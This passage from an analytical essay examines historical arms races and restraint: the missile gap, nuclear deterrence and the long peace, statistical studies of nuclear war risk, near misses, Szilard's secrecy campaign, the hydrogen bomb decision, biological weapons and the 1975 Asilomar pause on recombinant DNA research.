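Haydn Belfield, who wrote with Ruhl about mistaken arms races, treats the missile gap and the race with Germany as the same error. In both cases, well-meaning experts believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, pressed for a crash programme, and mainly hastened the arrival of a dangerous weapon. He estimates that they brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the build-up of long-range missiles by about five years. He adds that secrecy protected both mistakes, because the officials who knew better could not say so publicly. He advises people worried about a race to build advanced AI to be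 highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they start to sprint.

The estimate of a decade is a guess that assumes the United States would have been unwilling to pay for a bomb in peacetime, and the Cold War might have changed that quickly. Belfield's rule would also have been hard to follow in 1940, when there was almost no way to check and Germany still had a small chance of succeeding. He accepts that the physicists were arguably right to act on what they knew. Governments have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival, and many American officials were surprised by how soon the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

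The missile gap is the less excusable case, because American spy planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, and army and navy intelligence doubted the air force's high estimates. In both cases, though, better information came before the programme was complete and did little to slow it. President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and after learning that the United States was ahead, he went on expanding its missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then began the build-up that the Americans had feared, and by about 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

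## Nuclear deterrence: whether the bomb has prevented wars

The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear missiles in the 1960s, but they never fired them at each other or fought an open war. Many people credit the weapons with preventing one. Nobel made the same deterrence argument for a weapon he could only imagine. The argument is much stronger for the atomic bomb than for any earlier weapon, though it is still hard to test.

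### What the builders hoped

Niels Bohr reached Los Alamos at the end of 1943. Oppenheimer recalled in a 1964 talk, printed in *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023), that Bohr's first serious question was "is it really big enough?" Bohr wanted to know whether the bomb would make war intolerable. He had hoped for an end to large wars before. At the end of the First World War, he wrote to the physicist Ernest Rutherford that everyone around him was convinced Europe would never again see a war on that scale.

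But Bohr did not expect the bomb to keep the peace by itself. His July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, which he later made public in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), warned that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He hoped that the shared danger would persuade governments to open their laboratories and military preparations to one another. They did not, and Oppenheimer saw nothing in Stalin's behaviour to suggest that an earlier approach would have worked.

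Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist at Los Alamos who later championed the hydrogen bomb, held a grimmer version of the same hope. In early July 1945 he wrote to Szilard to explain why he would not join the protest against using the bomb on Japan. In the letter, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), he argued that nobody could outlaw any one weapon, and that the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely someone would use it in a real conflict. He thought humanity's slim chance lay in getting rid of war, and that people therefore had to learn that they would not survive another one. He wrote that dropping the bomb on an enemy "might even be the best thing" for teaching them this.

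Teller was defending the use of the bomb and offered no such defence of having built it. He told Szilard that he had worked on it "because the problems interested me" and that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the memoirs he published more than fifty years later. By then he no longer thought that releasing the bomb into the world had been terrible, but he regretted that the scientists had never worked out how to demonstrate it over Tokyo. The destruction of Hiroshima may have made later leaders more careful, as he had hoped, but nobody can say how they would have behaved after a demonstration.

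Neither man was describing the standoff that followed, in which two hostile powers kept thousands of these weapons pointed at each other for decades. Frisch and Peierls had come closer in 1940 with their "counter-threat", but the person who worked the idea out had not built any weapons.

### Why retaliation changes the calculation

Soon after Hiroshima, Oppenheimer called the bomb a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that this was true only if the attacker did not need to fear retaliation. A country that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own a few days later would gain nothing, he argued, even if it won the war. The American military establishment had so far existed mainly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

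Brodie did not think the bomb's horror would be enough to prevent war. People in the 1930s had probably hated war more than any generation before them, but war came anyway because a few dictators and their generals believed they could attack without heavy losses. A bomb that only one side could use would encourage that belief. Brodie thought it had to be made nearly certain that anyone who used the bomb would have it used against them.

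Even so, retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it, or even the belief in one, was enough. In the invented example used earlier for the wars before 1945, attacking was worth +20 to a government before it counted the damage. If nuclear retaliation would be worth −1,000, a 2% chance of it cancels that gain. If the government also fears a growing rival, so that continued peace is worth −40, a chance of just over 6% still deters it. Even very optimistic leaders may not want to take that risk.

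In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, identified three things that were new about the weapons: the scale of the destruction, the fact that both sides would suffer it, and its speed. Each removes a reason for risking war that leaders had in 1914. Leaders at that time could hope that only the enemy would be ruined, and that if the war went badly they would have time to negotiate before the losses became unbearable. Armies also had years to adapt to machine guns and gas, but nobody could count on having even a week to adapt to a nuclear attack.

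Deterrence depends on a *second-strike force*, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. Many commentators in the 1950s assumed that any country with a few bombs had one. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He estimated that even if the ten bombers stood in strong shelters at ten separate bases, the chance of one surviving such an attack was about one in a million.

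Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, so if each bomber has a 70% chance at each of the last five, about 17 in 100 succeed. If a surprise attack leaves only 10% of the bombers intact and the other chances stay the same, about two in 100 succeed.

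Vulnerable forces are also dangerous in a crisis, because each side may think it has to fire first or lose its weapons. Douhet's bombers had the same fault. Wohlstetter, writing during the missile-gap scare, greatly overrated what Soviet missiles could do in the early 1960s, but his distinction between striking first and striking second was sound. Missile submarines, which the US Navy began sending on patrol in 1960, did much to solve the problem he described, because an attacker could not find them all.

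The political scientist Kenneth Waltz drew the most optimistic conclusion. He argued that once a country has a force that can survive an attack, comparing arsenals is pointless, and "a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one" (quoted in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest). Governments have not acted as though they believed this, and the world's stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in 1986. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews four recent books on why nuclear powers keep competing for advantage long after each can destroy the other.

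The logic of deterrence also has a gap, because a government whose own cities are gone has little to gain by destroying the enemy's, and the enemy may therefore doubt that it would. The doubt is greater when the threat is meant to protect an ally. The economist Thomas Schelling answered that nobody has to make the final decision coolly, because any fighting between nuclear powers might get out of hand, and that possibility is frightening enough. Avey finds that even the sceptical books support this part of the theory. But if Schelling was right, deterrence works partly because accidents could happen, and removing all risk of accidental escalation might lead to more conventional wars.

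### The long peace and its other possible causes

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war against each other since 1945, provided that China is not counted as a great power during the Korean War. Chinese and American troops fought each other there from 1950 to 1953, but China was then poor and had no bomb. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period since 1945 the "long peace" in 1986 and attributed it partly to nuclear weapons. It has now lasted over 80 years, about twice as long as the peace among the major European powers before 1914.

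Long periods of peace have misled people before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reprints a passage from Henry Thomas Buckle's *History of Civilization in England* (1857). Buckle thought wars had been growing rarer for so long that, until the recent outbreak of the Crimean War, his country had enjoyed nearly forty years of peace, "a circumstance unparalleled" in the affairs of the world. Much worse wars followed in later decades.

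The best-known case against crediting the bomb is *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), by another political scientist, John Mueller. He accepted that the peace was real but argued that it would have happened without nuclear weapons. Everyone in power remembered a war that had killed about 50 million people. The two countries able to start another had won that one and were fairly content with what they held. Soviet leaders preferred subversion and revolution to invasion. And after two world wars, nobody could assume that a war between great powers would stay small.

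Mueller also doubted that the Soviet Union would have overrun Western Europe if the Americans had lacked the bomb. The Soviets could not have stopped the United States from mobilising as it had after 1941. Stalin knew what that mobilisation could produce, since the United States had sent him more than 400,000 trucks and half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. On this view, the fear of fighting such a war was already enough to deter the Soviets, and nuclear weapons added little to it. Mueller wrote that a jump from the 50th floor is probably more terrifying than one from the 5th, but that anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

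Jervis thought Mueller understated the difference between conventional and nuclear war. Most people in Germany and Japan survived the Second World War, and many prospered after it. The Soviet Union suffered terribly but gained so much power that its leaders could have judged the war worth fighting. A country can also win a conventional war quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel did in 1967. Jervis argued that without nuclear weapons, each side would have kept looking for a way to do the same. The deterrent Mueller described would fail if either side thought it had found one.

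Each of them seems right about part of the period. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and could do little damage to American cities for several years after that, yet the United States did not try to drive it out of Eastern Europe. Something other than fear of nuclear retaliation must have restrained the Americans. Mueller's causes look weaker as time passes, because fewer leaders remember 1945 and not all are content with their borders. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO governments sent weapons but ruled out sending their own troops to fight, and many openly gave the risk of nuclear war as a reason. Russia did not openly bomb the Polish depots that the weapons passed through. This restraint on both sides is some of the clearest evidence that fear of escalation still prevents a larger war. But Russia's weapons also protected its invasion, which complicates the humanitarian argument.

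### Counting the wars

Several researchers have used statistics to test whether nuclear weapons prevent war. They usually record whether each pair of countries fought in each year, then compare pairs with nuclear weapons to similar pairs without them. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war fell sharply when both countries had nuclear weapons, but that war and lesser disputes were more likely when only one had them.

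Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller then repeated the analysis and reported in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (2013) that a computational error had inflated the effect by a factor of several million. Taken literally, the earlier result meant that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller used methods better suited to such data and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. They were also not significantly more or less belligerent in smaller clashes.

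Regressions typically produce figures like 2.7 million when a group in the data contains no wars. The regression estimates the reduction in risk that fits best, but with no wars to explain, a bigger reduction always fits slightly better, and the computer stops at some absurd number. The sample is also small. By a rough count, pairs of nuclear states had existed for about 700 pair-years by 2000. If ordinary pairs fought in one year out of a thousand, the chance of seeing no wars in that many pair-years would be about 50% even if nuclear weapons did nothing. Bell and Miller's result therefore doesn't show that deterrence fails. The data are too limited to show whether it works, and a single war could change the estimate.

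Other studies find more modest effects. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and tried to account for ways nuclear states already differed from others. They found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained about turning to violence, but that the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Bell and Miller had found that nuclear states got into more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear states. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a later reanalysis, disputes this and finds that other countries are less likely to start a military dispute with a nuclear state.

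Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, asked whether the long peace is unusual in the first place. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, a chapter that restates results he first published in 2018, used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. He called the top quarter of them large, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths:

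| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars became rarer after 1939. Clauset simulated many alternative histories in which the underlying risk never changed. He kept the dates on which wars began and drew each war's size at random from the sizes of real wars. In 62% of these histories, at least one stretch was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. War sizes vary so much that long quiet periods occur by chance. Large wars would have to continue at the lower post-war rate for about another hundred years before the change became statistically significant.

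Clauset claims only that any change cannot have been dramatic. Even that may be too strong a claim about the effect of nuclear weapons. His 62% is the chance of a quiet stretch *anywhere* in the record, which is the right comparison for someone who notices a calm period and then looks for a reason. But people who credit the bomb have a date in mind beforehand. At the rate of 1823 to 1939, one would expect about ten large wars in the 64 years after 1939. If they arrived at random, the chance of five or fewer is about 5%. Using the average rate for the whole period raises this to about 15%. Neither figure proves that anything changed, but both are much more suggestive than 62%. His count also includes wars between countries without nuclear weapons, which the bomb was never supposed to prevent.

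Researchers still disagree about whether war has declined overall. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) contrasts Clauset's result with studies that find a decline. The answer depends largely on whether researchers divide war deaths by the world's population. Clauset points out that the population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline.

### Smaller wars between nuclear states

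Nuclear states have fought each other, though never on the scale of the world wars. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969. In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back in about two months of fighting around Kargil. It lost more than 500 soldiers, and estimates of Pakistan's losses range from a few hundred to several thousand.

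In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. The two countries then attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones, and each hit the other's air bases, until they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. The fighting killed scores of people.

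In 1965, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described how a stable nuclear balance may make smaller conflicts more likely, a problem others later named the *stability-instability paradox*. If both sides have second-strike forces, neither will start a nuclear war. Each then knows that the other will probably not escalate, so a border raid or a limited war becomes safer to start.

Kargil is the standard example of Snyder's argument, but a nearly opposite explanation fits it just as well. S. Paul Kapur, who studies South Asian security, argues that Pakistan acted boldly because escalation was a real danger. Its army was weaker than India's, and it could expect fear of a nuclear war to hold India back and bring in outside mediators. Snyder holds that small wars happen because the nuclear balance is secure, so making both arsenals safer would encourage them. On Kapur's account, it would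 discourage them. Formal theory gives Snyder some support. In Trager's (2024) model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, presumably because nobody dares to start one.

The bomb may still have kept these wars small. In 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought a war in which more than 10,000 soldiers died and Pakistan lost its eastern half. In 1999 the Indian government forbade its air force to cross the line dividing Kashmir, although this made the fighting harder for its troops. But in 2025 India bombed targets in Pakistan's most populous province, so this restraint seems to be weakening. If the next two clashes each go a little further than the last, they could be very dangerous.

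Nuclear states also fight each other through proxies. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict to the usual data and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. They suggest that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked such conflicts. The wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, in which each superpower armed the other's enemies, killed millions of people. The superpowers were so hostile that they might have fought through proxies even without the bomb, but if it diverted them from fighting directly, some of those deaths should be counted among its effects.

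### Near misses

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the nuclear missiles it was secretly installing in Cuba. On 27 October American destroyers dropped small signalling charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and according to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, its exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Orlov said that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of this story. Several of Kennedy's advisers were recommending an invasion of Cuba, without knowing that Soviet forces there already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against one.

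On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had detected no missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and the officers above him might well have reached the same conclusion, but they would have had only minutes to do so.

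Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A secret review for the American president concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, who used Soviet and East European sources, argued in 2020 that Moscow understood it was watching an exercise and that there was no real war scare. The aircraft alert suggests some Soviet concern, but it doesn't show that Soviet leaders were close to ordering an attack.

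These incidents are good evidence that warning systems fail and that leaders in a crisis can lack vital facts. They also show a danger that exists only because the weapons do. Anyone who credits the bomb with peace has to weigh that danger against the wars it prevented. The incidents are poor evidence of how large the danger was, because the list would look the same whether each one carried a larger or smaller risk of nuclear war. If there were ten equally serious incidents, a 5% risk in each would mean about a 40% chance of at least one nuclear war, while a 0.5% risk in each would mean about a 5% chance.

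Even the Cuban missile crisis can count in favour of deterrence, since Kennedy and Khrushchev were both frightened and both made concessions. Jervis noted that the more historians learned about the settlement, the more it looked like a compromise. Optimists can argue that some person or safeguard stopped the escalation in every case, and pessimists that it was luck. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* says "we don’t really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war".

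### How much 77 quiet years can prove

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so by August 2026 two hostile nuclear powers, or more, had existed for 77 years without a nuclear war. Suppose that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of 77 quiet years is

**(1 − p)⁷⁷**

If the yearly risk were 1%, the world would have had a 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%, chance of getting through the 77 years unharmed.

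| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 39% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

By the usual 95% standard, the record rules out only yearly risks above about 3.8%, though it favours lower figures. Someone who began by thinking 0.1% and 2% equally likely should now put about 81% on the lower one. That still leaves about a 19% chance that the yearly risk is 2%, which would make nuclear war in the next century very probable.

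The assumption of a constant, independent risk is certainly false. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at "between one in three and even". If the odds were one in three, those two weeks carried as much risk as 40 ordinary years at 1% a year. Governments also learned from the crisis, and Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link the next year. When the risk varies, the calculation still gives a rough limit on the average past risk, but the future could be safer or much more dangerous. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and several have hostile neighbours.

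Whether the bomb saves lives on balance depends partly on the yearly risk of nuclear war. Clauset estimates that, if the process behind wars has not changed, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War should occur about once in 161 years. That war killed about 50 million people, including civilians. If nuclear weapons prevent every such war, they save about 310,000 lives a year on average. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the weapons kill more people than they save, on average, once the yearly risk of such a war exceeds about 0.03%. A defender of deterrence could reasonably object that great powers without the bomb would have fought more often. If they would have fought a war the size of the Second World War every 50 years, the break-even risk rises to 0.1%.

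The death toll matters as much as the probability. A nuclear war that stopped after a few cities might kill ten million people, and the break-even risk would then be a hundred times higher. At the other extreme, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could ruin harvests and starve more than five billion people, though scientists dispute how much soot there would be.

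The deterrence argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for any earlier weapon. The mechanism is clear, leaders have described being restrained by it, and the great powers have gone longer without fighting each other than at any time in modern history. Whether relying on nuclear deterrence has been worth it depends on the yearly risk of nuclear war, which the historical record can barely measure. Showing with 95% confidence that this risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

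## Scientists and governments that held back

The build-it-first argument holds only if rivals will carry on whatever you do and falling behind them will be harmful. Physicists studying fission, advisers on the hydrogen bomb, an American president and a group of biologists all tested at least one of these conditions by holding back or urging others to. In several cases the rival did carry on, but the side that stopped suffered less than people had feared.

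### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he also proposed that physicists share dangerous results only within Britain, America and one or two other countries, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Few physicists took him seriously until news of fission reached New York in January 1939.

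Only two groups were then testing whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, one at Columbia University in New York and the other under Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia to keep the work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!", though he later agreed to follow the majority. By early April the Columbia physicists had asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers, and leading British physicists had promised support. Under the plan, scientists would still submit papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them.

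Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and needed published results to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. On 22 April 1939 his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. One of them, Paul Harteck, wrote to the German War Office.

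The war made physicists more willing to withhold their results. In the spring of 1940, Fermi's university persuaded him not to publish a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. That June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee held back the sensitive ones and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks, it controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement.

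### Did secrecy keep Germany from using graphite?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water both work, but graphite is much easier to obtain. Weart suggested in 1976 that publishing Fermi's measurement might have changed the course of the war, because German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and then never got enough heavy water.

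The measurements seem to support this. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area a nucleus presents to a neutron, given here in millibarns. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had obtained 3.0 for carbon. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg obtained 7.5, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8.

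But Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, find that the German graphite really was unsuitable because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Corrected for wartime errors, the neutron absorption cross-section of the best graphite that German industry made in quantity was 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest American graphite. The Americans owed much of this advantage to unusually clean petroleum coke from one company in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke of any kind.

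The Germans also worked out most of this for themselves. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 for pure carbon in 1939, and Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. The army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Fermi's figure would have confirmed that pure carbon was suitable but would not have helped anyone obtain it. At most, it might have led the Germans to look for boron a year earlier. Popp and colleagues also think heavy water was the right choice for Germany, and they date the army's decision to May 1940. If that date is right, a paper on an American measurement made in April could hardly have influenced the decision.

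Katja Grace examined the whole campaign in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That conclusion seems fair, and the graphite story is now too weak to add much to it.

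A paper published in June 1940, just before Breit's system took hold, supports the same conclusion. In it, two physicists at Berkeley gave evidence that uranium bombarded with neutrons turns into a long-lived new element, later called plutonium. Popp and colleagues report that German scientists read the paper and could have inferred that a reactor would make material for a bomb. This clue was more valuable than the graphite figure, but the Germans did very little with it.

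Secrecy could also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so his letter may not have mattered much. Szilard never proposed that his own side stop its research, and four months after Joliot-Curie's refusal he was drafting Einstein's letter to Roosevelt.

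### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic bomb heats and compresses forms of hydrogen until they fuse. Adding more fuel makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is what an aircraft or ship can carry. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, whose chairman was Robert Oppenheimer.

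In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though it gave such an effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of the eight members present, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the weapon. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that America's atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built and used one. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that the pledge would not require inspectors because a test "could be detected by available physical means". The same report asked for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

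McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed Truman's decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three chosen advisers for seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said there was no choice. Nobody had presented Fermi and Rabi's proposal to him as an option.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield in megatons |
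|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | First true hydrogen bomb design, too bulky to be a practical weapon | 10 |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer cake", a bomb partly powered by fusion | Almost 0.5 |
| March 1954 | United States | Hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft | 15 |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true hydrogen bomb | About 1.6 |

The first true American and Soviet hydrogen bombs came three years apart. Supporters of Truman's decision have often concluded from the first two rows that the United States won by only nine months, but that comparison uses the Soviet layer cake, a different and more limited design. In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, Wellerstein and Geist (2017) put its power at about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb, roughly equal to the largest American bomb without fusion.

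The Soviet Union would probably not have matched American restraint. Air Force Magazine (2015) dates Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb to 1948, two years before Truman decided to pursue one, and Bundy found no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who designed the Soviet "layer cake" bomb, wrote in his memoirs that those leaders would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness.

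In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York (1975) considered whether the United States would have been in danger if it had held back and the Soviets had not. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets still test a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The Americans, alarmed by the Soviet "layer cake" test in August 1953, begin a crash programme with better computers than they had in 1950, and test their own bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because building a useful number of bombs takes years. The United States also had more than 1,000 atomic bombs by 1953, perhaps ten times as many as the Soviet Union.

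York thought the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958 without the American test of 1952 to spur them on and its fallout to analyse. Russian sources have since undermined part of this. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the 1952 test and worked on a hopeless design until early 1954. But he also finds that Truman's decision and the American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent, so American restraint might still have delayed the Soviets somewhat.

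York's timetable assumes American physicists would have found the right design when they needed it. They found it in 1951, while working on the programme the committee had opposed. Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet" and doubted the committee would have written in the same tone if it had known of the design. Some of the advisers' restraint may therefore have depended on the bomb looking difficult. Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought any president who held back would have suffered very heavy political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough.

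Bundy mainly regretted that nobody had proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs before either side had one. A country could not be sure its bomb worked without a test, and the Americans had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from a distance. He did not claim that Stalin would have agreed. Later experience with test bans was mixed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, but in September 1961 the Soviets resumed with a large series that they had prepared in secret. All three countries did keep to the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere.

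### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would unconditionally give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. American scientists had spent more than 25 years turning anthrax, tularaemia and other diseases into weapons, and their trials at sea suggested that a single aircraft could infect people over a very large area.

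Nixon could give up germ weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had also argued to the government that germ weapons were cheap, and that by perfecting them the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it. This is nearly the reverse of the build-it-first argument, since in his view the leader's own research was the most likely way for its rivals to get the weapon.

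The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, making and keeping biological weapons, was signed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its own programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing more than 60 people downwind. The government blamed bad meat until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

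The history of germ weapons supports the build-it-first argument better than any other case. The United States ended its programme, while the Soviet Union promised to do the same but built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Western governments had suspicions but did not grasp its scale until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

Even so, neither the American renunciation nor the Soviet breach led to the use of biological weapons in war. The United States gave up very little by ending its programme. The Soviet Union could not use a secret arsenal to deter or threaten anyone, and a germ attack on the United States would still have risked nuclear retaliation. Keeping the American programme would probably not have restrained the Soviets, because they had worked on such weapons since the 1920s.

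The weapons were not used, but that is only weak evidence that the danger was small. If the yearly risk was constant, 20 years without use, from 1972 to 1992, would rule out only risks above about 14% a year. The Soviet programme also trained thousands of people in skills that terrorists or other governments might have bought.

The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Breaches were also much harder to detect from outside than nuclear tests, because a factory can grow anthrax in the same tanks it uses for vaccines. Negotiators worked on a system of inspections from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected it, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

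Inspections might have reassured the Soviets as well as exposed them. Alibek said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their abandoned plants in December 1991. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence against relying on promises that nobody can check, but weaker evidence of what a rival would do under inspection.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms, join the pieces and copy them inside bacteria. Paul Berg at Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and relatives of the bacterium live in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in 1971 to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

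In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, in combinations not found in nature. The other would copy genes from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide how to proceed.

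About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. For riskier experiments, scientists would work in sealed rooms and cabinets and use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The group still ruled out a few experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

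Nobody has found a serious violation of the pause, which lasted about seven months. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique and signed the letter, supplied other laboratories with the ring of DNA they needed to carry genes into bacteria, and asked them to promise not to use it for the riskiest work. Public funders on both sides of the Atlantic backed the pause, so a scientist who ignored it risked losing funding and alienating colleagues. Most biological research could continue during the pause.

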